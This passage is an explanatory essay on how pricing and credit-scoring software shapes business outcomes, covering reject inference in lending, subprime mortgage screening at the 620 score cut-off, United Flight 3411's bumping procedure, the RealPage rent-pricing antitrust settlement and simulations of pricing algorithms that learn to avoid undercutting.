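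Sensible overrides can distort the data in the other direction. Suppose 1,000 applicants have missed payments, and 100 of them had been ill and have recovered. Of those 100, 2% would default, compared with 12% of the other 900. Loan officers approve only the 100, and two default. A model trained on these loans, with no information about illness, would treat missed payments as harmless. If the lender then automated its decisions and accepted all 1,000 applicants, about 110 would default.

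A lender has to lend to some of the applicants it would normally refuse to find out whether they would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved in the usual way.

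Monedo's usual process kept out many bad borrowers, but also good ones. According to the researchers, it normally accepted 20 to 40% of applicants. If so, the two default figures imply that roughly 16 to 27% of the people it refused would have repaid.

The missing outcomes also make models look better than they are. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a lender that tested its model only on accepted applicants would have expected about 1% of its new loans to go bad, but the true figure was 21%.

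### Reject inference

Lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they refused, so they have long estimated how those applicants would have behaved and added the estimates to their data. This is called reject inference. In its simplest form, the lender scores the refused applicants with its existing model, labels the low scorers as defaulters and the rest as good borrowers, and trains a new model on the enlarged data, so the new model learns partly from the old model's predictions.

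Parceling is more cautious. The lender groups refused applicants by score and assumes a default rate for each group, often higher than the rate for accepted applicants with the same scores. It then randomly labels applicants in each group as defaulters to match the assumed rate. Reweighting gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, using only observed outcomes.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained models in these and other ways, then tested them on Monedo's random loans. The table gives the share of bad loans among the 20 to 40% of applicants each model ranked safest:

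| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Label them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Label them with the existing model | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| The researchers' own method | 22.1% |

Most of the established methods made little difference, and some did harm. The researchers' own method labels only a small, carefully chosen set of refused applicants, because they found that labeling all of them added more error than it removed. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, also avoid labeling refused applicants who look too different from accepted ones. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a field that is still divided, where some attribute any benefit to chance and others expect moderate gains.

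Kozodoi and colleagues tested credit models on data that included refused applicants. They treated those applicants' existing scores as rough probabilities of default, drew possible outcomes many times and averaged the results. They estimate that using this test to choose how many applicants to accept could add up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents from their new training method. They were evaluating their own methods at a single lender, where several of them had worked.

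A deeper reason why reject inference disappoints is that lenders rarely have the kind of fact that would help. A lender can work out how acceptance depended on risk that its records do not show, without lending to anyone new, if it has a fact that predicts repayment but did not itself affect who was accepted. Bücker (2026) explains in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that a lender that wants to avoid defaults will already have used every recorded fact that helps to predict them, so the facts it ignored are mostly useless.

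Bücker reexamined a 2013 study he had co-written. A German bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The original study relied on how long applicants had lived at their current address, which had almost no effect on acceptance but also almost no connection with default. It estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good borrower than for a bad one with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker found that the data were compatible with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

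Bücker also checked a larger sample, 1.8 million applications to the US online lender Lending Club, and found that none of the six recorded characteristics was suitable. A fact the lender learned only after making its decisions could still work in principle, if it improved the prediction.

### What managers' delays reveal

Hotels that use pricing software also see sales only at the prices they charged, and they raise prices when demand is strong. High prices and high sales therefore tend to occur together, which can make it look as if higher prices attract guests. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2022) reports this problem at the nine hotels described earlier. When the analysis left out the software's recommendations, it often found that higher prices increased bookings or hardly affected them.

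They got around the problem by using the managers' delays in changing prices. Suppose a group of hotels sells 15 rooms a day for a certain weekend at €100. On Monday the city announces a festival and the software recommends €120, but the managers do not change the price until Wednesday. The hotels sell 30 rooms a day on Monday and Tuesday, then 28 a day at the new price. Comparing Wednesday with Tuesday, when demand was just as strong, shows that the increase cut sales by about 7%. This is in line with the study's estimate that the median hotel lost 1% of its bookings for every €3 it added to the price. Comparing Wednesday with the previous week would wrongly suggest that the increase nearly doubled sales.

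The comparison works only if the delay is unrelated to demand, and there is good evidence that it often was. One hotel's manager seldom changed prices on Thursdays or Sundays, although the software's recommendations changed fairly evenly through the week. Managers made just over half of all price changes by accepting every recommendation for a room type for a whole week of stays, which looks more like clearing a backlog than reacting to news.

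Garcia and colleagues also have to assume that the recommendation reflects everything the manager knows about demand. This assumption is more plausible because the vendor trained managers to pass on local news. Garcia and colleagues later inferred exaggeration at the same hotels, but that does not necessarily make their estimates inaccurate. The estimates stayed accurate in a simulation with systematically biased recommendations.

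A hotel manager's delay is useful for estimating demand because no judgment went into it. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the same method would fail for a loan officer who departs from a score after learning something about the applicant. The loans that officer approves differ from the others in ways the data do not record.

### Deliberate experiments

A hotel that applied every recommendation immediately would lose this source of information, because it would never have a few days of strong demand at the old price. Full automation could still earn more, since late price changes are expensive, but the hotel would need another way to learn how guests respond to prices.

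The software could wait a random number of days before making some of its price changes. These delays would imitate the managers' delays but would be guaranteed to have nothing to do with demand. The software could also set some prices slightly too high or too low on purpose. Small errors cost little. Garcia and colleagues estimate that a hotel with 2,000 prices, each wrong by €7, would lose about €40 a day. If only a tenth of the prices were wrong by that much, it would lose about €4.

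A hotel learns slowly from small price changes. If a €7 increase cuts bookings by 2.3%, the hotel needs roughly 30,000 bookings, split between the two prices, to distinguish the effect from chance. The median hotel in the study had fewer than 7,500 in 14 months. Tripling the change to €21 reduces the number needed to about 3,300, but if losses grow with the square of the error, each wrong price costs nine times as much. The hotel would then learn faster for about the same total cost. A vendor could spread that cost by pooling data from many hotels, although guests in different places may respond differently. Garcia and colleagues think that often only the largest and most technically advanced firms can run price experiments.

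Customers who delay booking can also distort the results. At the largest hotel in the study, about a third of customers seemed willing to wait in the hope of a lower price. A temporary price increase there would delay some bookings rather than prevent them, so an experiment that counted only sales on the day of the increase would exaggerate the effect of price.

In lending, the equivalent experiment is to approve some applicants whom the model would refuse. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, tested this on three loan datasets. They found that without such approvals, repeated retraining could raise a model's accuracy while its recall, the share of defaulters it catches, collapsed.

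A model's accuracy can rise while it catches a smaller share of defaulters, because high accuracy is easy to achieve when few borrowers in the data default. Suppose 200 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, and a model catches 120 of them and wrongly flags 60 good borrowers. It is right 86% of the time, and its recall, the share of defaulters it catches, is 60%. In a later sample of 1,000 with only 50 defaulters, a model that catches five and wrongly flags five good borrowers is right 95% of the time, but its recall is only 10%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the model had improved.

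In these tests, approving 2 to 5% of refused applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at what Scarone and Baeza-Yates call near-zero cost. It can cost considerably more in a risky market. Kozodoi and colleagues assume that a typical small loan is $375 at 17% interest and that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. Under those assumptions, a lender would lose about $80 per loan, or $158,000 in total, on a sample like Monedo's, with two-thirds of the loans going bad. The borrowers who defaulted would also be left with a debt they couldn't pay and a worse credit record.

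An optimizer that maximizes the expected profit on each application will not run this experiment by itself, because it rejects every applicant whose loan is predicted to lose money. Someone at the firm has to set aside money for test loans and defend that spending. Accuracy, the usual measure of success, makes this harder, since Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that a lender judging its model by accuracy would choose to make no test loans.

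## When a score or metric stands in for the real goal

Accuracy is a proxy objective, a measurable target that a firm uses in place of what it wants. A lender wants to make money over many years. Its software cannot calculate how much each applicant will add to long-term profit, so it predicts default instead, and managers judge the software by how often its predictions are right. Airline software maximizes revenue from the flights now on sale for much the same reason.

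Some proxies are poor measures from the start. Credit2B's model, for example, predicted whether a customer would pay on time, but the suppliers who used it also wanted sales.

Some measures are good until people act on them. In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it for control, an observation now called Goodhart's law. The number of loans an officer approves may be a fair sign of how hard the officer works, but when a Chinese lender displayed that number on a large screen, officers who had fallen behind made worse loans.

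A proxy can also benefit one party at another's expense. A lender that sells its mortgages is paid when a buyer accepts the loan, and the buyer loses money if the borrower defaults. If the buyer looks mainly at the credit score, the lender profits from any loan with a high enough score, whether or not the borrower repays.

All of these problems may have affected US subprime mortgages, which lenders made to riskier borrowers at higher cost. Economists still disagree about how much each one mattered.

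### The 620 cut-off

Subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. Over roughly the same period, the share of these loans that lenders securitized, or bundled and sold to investors, rose from under 30% to over 80%. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, asked whether lenders checked borrowers less carefully when a loan was easy to sell.

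Keys and colleagues compared borrowers on either side of a FICO score of 620, rather than sold loans with unsold ones, because sold and unsold loans may differ in other ways. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had warned lenders in the mid-1990s about scores below 620, and the researchers argued that investors in subprime loans later adopted the number as a rule of thumb. A borrower who scores 621 is almost the same risk as one who scores 619, but if they were right, the first borrower's loan was much easier to sell.

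The argument depends on a distinction between hard and soft information. Hard information, such as a credit score, is easy to record and pass on to a buyer. Soft information, such as how secure the applicant's job seems, takes effort to collect, and the buyer cannot verify it. A lender that expects to sell the loan therefore has less reason to collect soft information.

The data covered more than a million home loans made from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold. The researchers focused on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income. There were about 110% more of these loans just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. Despite the better scores, the loans just above 620 defaulted more often, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average of about 5%, although interest rates and loan sizes relative to home values were nearly the same on both sides.

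Fully documented loans had a similar break at 600, with about twice as many loans above the line, but the researchers found no significant difference in defaults there. That fits their explanation, because an officer has less to learn by asking questions when the file already contains proof of income and savings.

The score was also not well suited to mortgages. It predicted whether a borrower would have a credit problem, from a missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years, but a mortgage can last 30 years. Researchers at Freddie Mac had found in 1993 that the score's predictive power fell by about a quarter when they looked three to five years ahead. The score also did not include income or assets. It was still useful, but a lender that relied on it alone was not checking whether the borrower could afford the house.

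### Lenders' own rules

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that lenders changed their behavior at a credit score of 620, but they trace the cut-off to guidelines on how lenders should check applicants, not to a rule about which loans investors would buy.

In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders setting out three levels of review based on credit scores. Applicants above 660 needed a basic review, those between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and those below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae set similar levels in 1997. Neither company refused to buy loans made to applicants below 620, and Fannie Mae said it had no minimum score. But lenders that sold to them had agreed to follow the guidelines, and the two companies built the cut-offs into their underwriting software.

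A sharp cut-off can make sense even for a lender that keeps every loan. Bubb and Kaufman show this with a model in which investigating an applicant has a fixed cost. Suppose investigating costs $500 and identifies half of the people who would default, and each default costs the lender $20,000. Investigating pays only if more than 5% of applicants would default, because 5% × ½ × $20,000 is $500.

If applicants reach that 5% at a score of 620, the lender approves everyone just above it, and 50 loans in 1,000 go bad. Just below 620, it investigates 1,000 similar people, refuses 25 of the 50 who would default, and lends to the other 975. The default rate is therefore 5% above the line and 2.6% below it. This gap appears even though the lender has sold no loans and has not been careless, because the extra defaults above 620 cost less than the investigations that would have prevented them.

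Keys and colleagues could not rule this out with their main data, which contained only loans that lenders had sold. If a lender sells 91 of its 100 loans at a credit score of 619 and 182 of its 200 loans at 620, the number of sold loans doubles, but the lender is equally likely to sell each loan, so it has the same incentive to check borrowers at both scores.

Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. For loans made from 2003 to 2007, they measured how much the default rate over three years, and the share of loans sold, changed at each cut-off:

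| Loans and cut-off | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary size, 620 | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Ordinary size, 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Jumbo, 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Jumbo, 660 | +3.2 | not significant |

The first figure compares with a default rate of 23.2% around 620. Jumbo loans are too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, so nearly all the ones lenders sold went to private investors. For ordinary loans, defaults jumped at both cut-offs while the share sold fell very slightly, which is hard to explain if easier sales caused the jump.

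In reply, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, found the effect in subprime loans with low documentation. It appeared in both the share of loans that lenders sold and how quickly they sold them. Speed matters because a lender has to keep a loan that goes bad before it can be sold. They also objected that Bubb and Kaufman had combined two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private investors.

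Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets were not separate, because 18% of the ordinary-sized loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They found that the time lenders took to sell loans changed only slightly at the cut-offs. They also objected to studying low-documentation loans alone, because asking for less proof of income is one way of checking less, and the share of such loans also jumped at 620.

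The two sides also disagree about a natural experiment. Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending in 2002, and rating agencies became reluctant to rate bundles containing loans from those states. Keys and colleagues report that the break at 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and returned after the states relaxed them. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the laws restricted risky lending directly and so could have changed defaults without affecting sales. They also found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

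Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the jump at 620. It also accounts for the same pattern at 660 and for lenders' continued use of the cut-offs in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. Securitization may still have made lenders careless. If they had become careless at every score, comparing 619 with 621 would not reveal it.

Neither side disputes that lenders looked less closely at people just above the 620 cutoff, or that those people's loans turned out worse. Whether this was a failure depends on why lenders did it. If Keys and colleagues are right, lenders saved themselves work at investors' expense. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders were following a rule that the largest buyers had asked for and had sensible grounds for. Even so, lenders charged only 0.06 percentage points more interest just above the cutoff than just below it.

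Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's programs calculated risk as a smooth function of the credit score, so 619 and 620 were nearly equivalent. People then added the cut-off that treated the two scores differently.

### Models that expected too few defaults

Investors in subprime loans and the agencies that rated the loans relied on statistical models to predict how many borrowers would default. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that these models failed partly because securitization had changed how lenders behaved.

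Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to subprime loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of them, and used it to predict defaults on loans made from 2001 onwards. The model underpredicted defaults, and the error grew as securitization spread. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, and larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones. Loan officers could have learned the most by questioning these borrowers.

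In a check, a model fitted to low-documentation loans from the first part of the 1997–2000 period predicted defaults on loans made in 1999 and 2000 with an average error close to zero. A model could therefore predict near-future defaults reasonably well as long as lenders kept working the same way.

The cause is similar to that in the earlier example, where loan officers' overrides made missed payments look harmless. People had screened the borrowers using facts missing from the model's data. If 150 of 1,000 similar applicants would default and loan officers reject 100 of those after interviews, 50 of the 900 loans default, and the model learns a default rate of 5.6%. Once the lender stops interviewing and approves everyone, 15% default, but the model still predicts 5.6%.

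Selling loans gives a lender a reason to stop interviewing applicants. If an interview costs $500, a default costs $20,000, and interviewing 1,000 applicants catches 100 who would default, each interview prevents an average of $2,000 in losses. A lender that keeps all its loans saves the full amount. One that sells 30% of them still saves $1,400 per applicant, but one that sells 80% saves only $400, less than the interview costs. The buyer would be willing to pay for the interview but can't tell whether it took place.

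Interest rates also suggest that lenders were using less soft information. The credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Lenders might have become better at pricing the facts they could measure, so this is weaker evidence than the prediction errors.

Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation, because they are likely to hit borrowers with low scores and small down payments hardest and so produce much the same pattern of errors. But about half of the error remained even when Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which nobody could have known when the loan was made.

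Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitization is the main reason default models fail. They tested models on mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 and found that both logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees, could be very inaccurate even for loans made after private securitization had collapsed. They think the same borrower characteristics go with different risks at different times, because borrowers' expectations and the economic conditions that follow a loan keep changing. Training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests.

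The later failures show that restoring the old incentives would not have made the models reliable. But models can fail for more than one reason, and changes in lending probably still account for some of the error in the subprime years, perhaps as much as the half that house prices could not explain.

Rajan and colleagues call this a case of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to past behavior can mislead once people have a reason to behave differently. Goodhart's law describes the same danger for whoever sets a target. Investors priced loans by a few recorded facts because those facts had predicted default, and the pricing gave lenders a reason to neglect everything else.

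Most of the blame belongs to the people who relied on the models. The models correctly described the relationship between scores and defaults in the late 1990s, when loan officers were still turning away many bad risks. Investors and rating agencies assumed that the scores alone identified the bad risks. They had some chance to notice their mistake. Rajan and colleagues' model was already predicting too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while house prices were rising. Standard & Poor's, one of the main rating agencies, raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the market had begun to collapse.

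### What revenue per flight leaves out

Revenue management software normally maximizes what a single flight or hotel night will earn, without counting how prices affect whether customers come back. If a hotel charges a regular guest $220 instead of $150 on a busy night, it earns an extra $70. But if the guest brings in $600 a year in profit and the higher price raises the chance that they will stay elsewhere next year by 15 percentage points, the hotel loses $90 on average. The $70 appears in that night's results, while the $90 loss is spread over the next year and is hard to trace to the price because the guest may have left for other reasons.

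Overbooking has the same problem. Airlines sell more tickets than a plane has seats because some passengers do not turn up. For example, a plane might have 70 seats, a nonrefundable fare of $150, and passengers who each have a 95% chance of showing up. If more than 70 arrive, the airline pays $800 to each person it leaves behind.

| Ticket | Chance that selling it leaves one more person behind | Expected cost at $800 | Expected cost at $1,800 |
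|---|---|---|---|
| 71st | 2.6% | $21 | $47 |
| 72nd | 11.8% | $94 | $212 |
| 73rd | 28.1% | $225 | $505 |

An airline that counts only the $800 in compensation for each passenger left behind should sell 72 tickets, since the 72nd brings in $150 and adds $94 in expected compensation. If each of those passengers also takes $1,000 of future business to a rival, the true cost per passenger is $1,800 and the airline should stop at 71. The optimizer can make either calculation, but someone has to enter the $1,000. Compensation appears in the accounts, while lost goodwill has to be estimated, so a firm can easily enter zero without deciding that goodwill is worthless.

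### United Express Flight 3411

On April 9, 2017, airport security officers in Chicago dragged David Dao, a doctor, off a United Express plane to make room for airline staff. Dao suffered a concussion, broke his nose and lost two front teeth, according to his lawyer. Overbooking did not cause the incident, although people often say it did.

*United Shares Comprehensive Timeline of UA3411* (Klint, 2017) reproduces United's account, in which the plane had 70 seats and United had sold one ticket too many. No one volunteered to take a later flight, so before boarding United turned away one customer who had no assigned seat, compensated them and booked them on another flight. An overbooking model allows for roughly this outcome.

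United then needed four more seats for a crew due to fly out of Louisville the next morning, because a mechanical problem had delayed the crew's earlier flight. Without the crew, United expected to cancel at least one flight and disrupt more than 100 passengers. The other customers were already seated. This is why a spokesperson could say that the flight was not overbooked, as Fortune (2017) reported.

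Agents offered $800 in travel credit, plus a hotel and meals, and nobody accepted. They then used United's procedure for removing passengers against their will. According to Fox Business' *How United selects passengers for involuntary bumping*, United says the process is automated and gate agents do not decide who goes. It first picks anyone without a seat assignment, then the passengers who paid the lowest fares, and breaks ties by check-in time. It protects customers with frequent-flyer status, unless everyone on the plane has status, and it never picks unaccompanied children or passengers with disabilities.

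The procedure selected two couples. One couple left the plane, but Dao refused. Another passenger then offered to go for $1,000, but United needed two volunteers to let both Dao and his wife stay. Nobody else would leave without a guarantee of reaching Louisville that night, so United called the security officers.

Fare and frequent-flyer status are proxies for how much a customer is worth to the airline, but they are poor measures of how much a particular passenger needs to travel that day. Someone on a cheap ticket may have patients to see in the morning, while someone who paid twice as much would stay another night for $1,500. Higher offers would have been a better way to find out who was willing to wait. Paying four people $2,000 each would have cost $8,000, or $80 for each of the 100 passengers whose flight United was trying to save.

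The ranking itself was lawful. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) found that United's criteria were not discriminatory. It found two violations but took no enforcement action. United had initially paid one passenger the wrong compensation, and it had not given Dao and his wife written notice of their rights at the airport. Because witnesses contradicted one another, the department could not establish whether United had broken the rule that an airline may remove people only if too few volunteer.

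Oscar Munoz, United's chief executive, blamed the company's rules, saying in a statement quoted by DW that "our policies got in the way of our values". In testimony to Congress, *Oversight of U.S. Airline Customer Service* (Munoz, 2017), he said that United had booked the crew too late, offered too little and called the police when nobody's safety was at risk. Most important, in his view, employees "did not have the authority to do what was right".

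The software selected passengers using United's criteria, but it did not set the size of the offer or call the officers. Gate staff could see that the plan was going badly, but by Munoz's account they lacked the authority to try something else.

The usual count of denied boardings would have given little warning. *Oversight of U.S. Airline Customer Service* (2017), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's record of the hearing at which Munoz testified, reports that airlines denied boarding to 40,000 passengers the year before, in a country where hundreds of millions of people fly each year. A manager could reasonably have called that a success. But a traveler who readily accepts a check and one whom officers injure on video each add one to the count, and a case of the second kind brought the chief executive before Congress.

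Most of the changes that followed concerned employees' authority and what United would pay for a passenger's seat. United raised its maximum offer to $10,000, stopped making seated passengers give up their places except for safety or security reasons, and required crews to book at least an hour before departure unless there were empty seats. It also cut overbooking on flights where few people had volunteered in the past, particularly on small planes and on the last flight of the day to a destination. As in the earlier example, this meant United had decided that leaving someone behind on those flights cost more than it had assumed.

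Munoz also promised an automated system that would ask passengers at check-in whether they would give up their seats on an overbooked flight, and for how much. This adds the passenger's own interests to a calculation previously based on fares and loyalty status. But it measures only what passengers will accept that day, so if someone takes $500 and never flies with United again, the airline records only the $500, not the lost future fares.

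## Many firms relying on the same or similar software

After Flight 3411, United could fix much of the problem by changing its own rules. But some harms appear only when many firms use the same or similar software, so a firm may find nothing wrong even if it checks its own system carefully.

Firms' reliance on the same or similar software can cause harm in three ways. A vendor may use each client's private data to advise that client's rivals on pricing. Pricing programs that firms run separately may learn that undercutting one another is unprofitable. And lenders that rely on one credit score may all refuse the same good borrower. In the two pricing cases the firms earn more, so a firm that noticed would have little reason to complain.

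### How RealPage allegedly used rivals' data

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains the data-sharing allegations against RealPage, the rent software company, in connection with Willow Bridge, a Dallas company that manages more than 240,000 apartments. Together with the terms of RealPage's own settlement, it describes a process with three stages:

1. Collection. Every day, RealPage received data from the programs that landlords use to run their buildings. The data covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' replies and expected occupancy.
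2. Training. RealPage used data from competing landlords to build models that predict, for example, how likely a tenant is to renew.
3. Recommendation. The software also drew on rivals' private data when it recommended a rent for a particular floor plan.

Anyone can look up a rival's advertised rents, but private data also shows what tenants really pay and how many apartments are about to become empty. Suppose two buildings both advertise apartments at $2,000 a month, but one gives new tenants a free month without advertising it, which cuts the average rent over a year to $1,833. The other building may take months to learn why it is losing tenants. If its software accounts for the discount and immediately recommends a lower rent, the first building gains few tenants from its offer and has less reason to make one.

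The government also alleged that landlords who adopted the software had effectively agreed with RealPage to align their pricing, because they knew that competitors used the same product and understood its likely effect. This claim does not require that every landlord accepted every recommendation.

RealPage denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said the software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Pooled data can also change rents without collusion. For example, a landlord who learns early that demand is falling across the city may cut rents sooner out of self-interest. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this information effect from coordination in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.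 They say recent antitrust cases have tended to conflate the two.

### The effect on rents

The main estimate comes from Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026). They combined data on which management companies had adopted pricing software with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Rents in buildings with the software responded more to the market and were lower in downturns and higher in recoveries. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that, in recoveries, areas where more landlords used such software had higher rents and more empty apartments.

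None of that proves coordination, since a landlord that prices well on its own would also raise rents in a recovery. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared two theories. In one, each landlord maximizes its own profit. In the other, landlords with the same software set rents as if maximizing their combined profit.

Software that maximizes the combined profit of several landlords can raise a rent that a landlord acting alone would leave unchanged, because some tenants who leave one building move into another that uses the same software. Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants paying $2,000 a month each and makes $1,500 a month on each of them. If it raises the rent by $25 and two tenants leave, it gains $2,450 a month from the other 98 but loses $3,000, so the increase costs it $550. But if one of the two moves into a building that uses the same software and earns the same margin, that building's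 landlord gains $1,500, and the two landlords together gain $950.

The researchers cannot see landlords' costs, but they can use the observed rents to calculate the costs each theory implies. Tests of this kind favor the theory whose implied costs appear least affected by changes in competition. Here, the test favored the theory that landlords set rents to maximize their combined profit, with an average markup of $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.26 billion a year.

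The result depends on how landlords are assumed to set prices without the software. In a 2023 version of the study, coordination fit the data better only if those landlords priced efficiently, which the researchers did not assume. The estimate is therefore less certain than the finding that the software responded faster to the market.

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), White House economists put the cost of coordination higher, at an average of $70 a month for each apartment priced with the software, or $3.8 billion in 2023. They estimated that RealPage's algorithms priced nearly one in four rentals in multifamily buildings. They did not try to measure the software's overall effect on rents, which would include any benefit from better pricing.

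Some economists are surprised that the lower figure is so small. An article published by PYMNTS, drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, offers an explanation. Apartment buildings are usually close to full, so they have little room for tenants who leave a rival building because its rent went up. In the example above, if the second building had no vacancy, the two landlords would lose a combined $550 and have no reason to coordinate. A small effect on rents is therefore compatible with coordination, but it also means that landlords had less to gain from coordinating.

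A landlord could not identify a $25 markup from its own records. The markup is 1.25% of a $2,000 rent, well within the 3% daily change that RealPage's auto-accept feature allowed by default, and it would look like a successful price increase.

### The settlement

RealPage and the federal government proposed a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina signed off on it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports. It involves no financial penalty, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). The main terms that the Department of Justice negotiated concern data and the design of the software:

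| Part of the software | What RealPage has to do |
|---|---|
| Rivals' private data used to recommend rents | Stop using it, with an exception for buildings that have little history |
| Rivals' private data used to train models | Use only data that is at least 12 months old and not from current leases |
| Local patterns in that data | Model differences between states, but nothing more local |
| Auto-accept | Make each user set its own limits |
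| Caps on daily changes to a recommended rent | Allow falls as large as rises |
| Target number of leases | Stop lowering it, except to round |

The last two rows cover features that could push rents up even without rivals' data. If the software's target is to fill 18 of a building's 20 empty apartments, it will recommend a higher rent than if the target is all 20. If recommended rents can rise by 4% a day but fall by only 2%, they will take about twice as long to come down as to go up.

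The exception applies to buildings with less than two years of their own data whose owner has no comparable building. RealPage may then borrow data from another owner, but only from outside the metropolitan area, and it may not use the same borrowed data for competing owners in that area. It also may not give different owners in one area the same artificial demand curve, because two landlords whose software assumes identical demand could arrive at similar rents even under a ban on sharing data.

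A monitor will check RealPage's compliance with the settlement for three years, with a possible 18-month extension, and can inspect the company's code and how it trains its models. Rent software had never had this kind of outside validation, although the monitor checks for antitrust problems, not the quality of the recommendations. The monitor's reports are mostly confidential. Within five years, the government can ask the court for further relief if the settlement fails to repair the harm it alleged.

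Under the settlement, landlords can keep using the same software, and RealPage can still recommend rents from public data. If many landlords apply the same formula to the same listings, their rents may still rise and fall together. The settlement makes that less likely, but only comparing rents across many landlords would show whether it has worked.

Other RealPage cases continue. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements between renters and the companies they had sued. At the estimated $25 a month, nearly $360 million equals about three and a half months of extra rent on 4.2 million apartments. The settling defendants deny all the allegations, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software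 Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

Nine states are also still suing RealPage. They had to argue that its federal settlement did not make their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) says the court refused to dismiss the case around the start of October. A separate case in the District of Columbia will no longer go to trial in March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

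### Whether freedom to say no makes a difference

US law treats an agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, so plaintiffs do not have to prove that it caused harm. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. In the renters' case, the Tennessee court chose the rule of reason. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), it did so because landlords had adopted the software at different times, had not communicated directly, had no way to enforce a conspiracy, and had not fully delegated pricing to the algorithm. The court also considered algorithmic pricing too new to be treated as automatically illegal.

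Keeping a person in charge thus gave landlords a legal advantage, regardless of its effect on their rents. It helped hotels more in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025. Guests had sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that licensed pricing software from the same company, Cendyn, but remained free to reject the software's recommendations. By the time of the appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and argued only that the licenses restrained competition. The court upheld the dismissal of the case because the licenses did not limit how the hotels set their prices.

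RealPage's customers could also reject its recommendations, and by the government's figures they accepted fewer than half, so the freedom to refuse cannot fully distinguish the cases. The more important difference is probably that the government accused RealPage of using rivals' private information, while the guests did not argue on appeal that Cendyn's software passed confidential information between hotels.

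A rule that relied on users' right to reject recommendations would be easy to satisfy. The hotel managers whom Garcia and colleagues studied had that right, yet when they changed a price, they still mostly copied the software's recommendation. The RealPage settlement is stricter because it bars the company from impeding overrides or rewarding its staff for getting recommendations accepted.

### Programs that learn not to undercut each other

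Pricing programs might keep prices high even when firms share no vendor or private data. A firm that cuts its price wins customers, but only until its rivals respond. If a program learns from experience that every cut starts a price war, it may stop cutting.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed this in simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, in which each program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been, given the prices both firms charged in the previous period. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimated value, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

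In a typical case with two firms, profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. For example, a firm that would earn $100 under competition and $150 under monopoly would earn about $142. Profits ended up 64% of the way with three firms and 56% with four.

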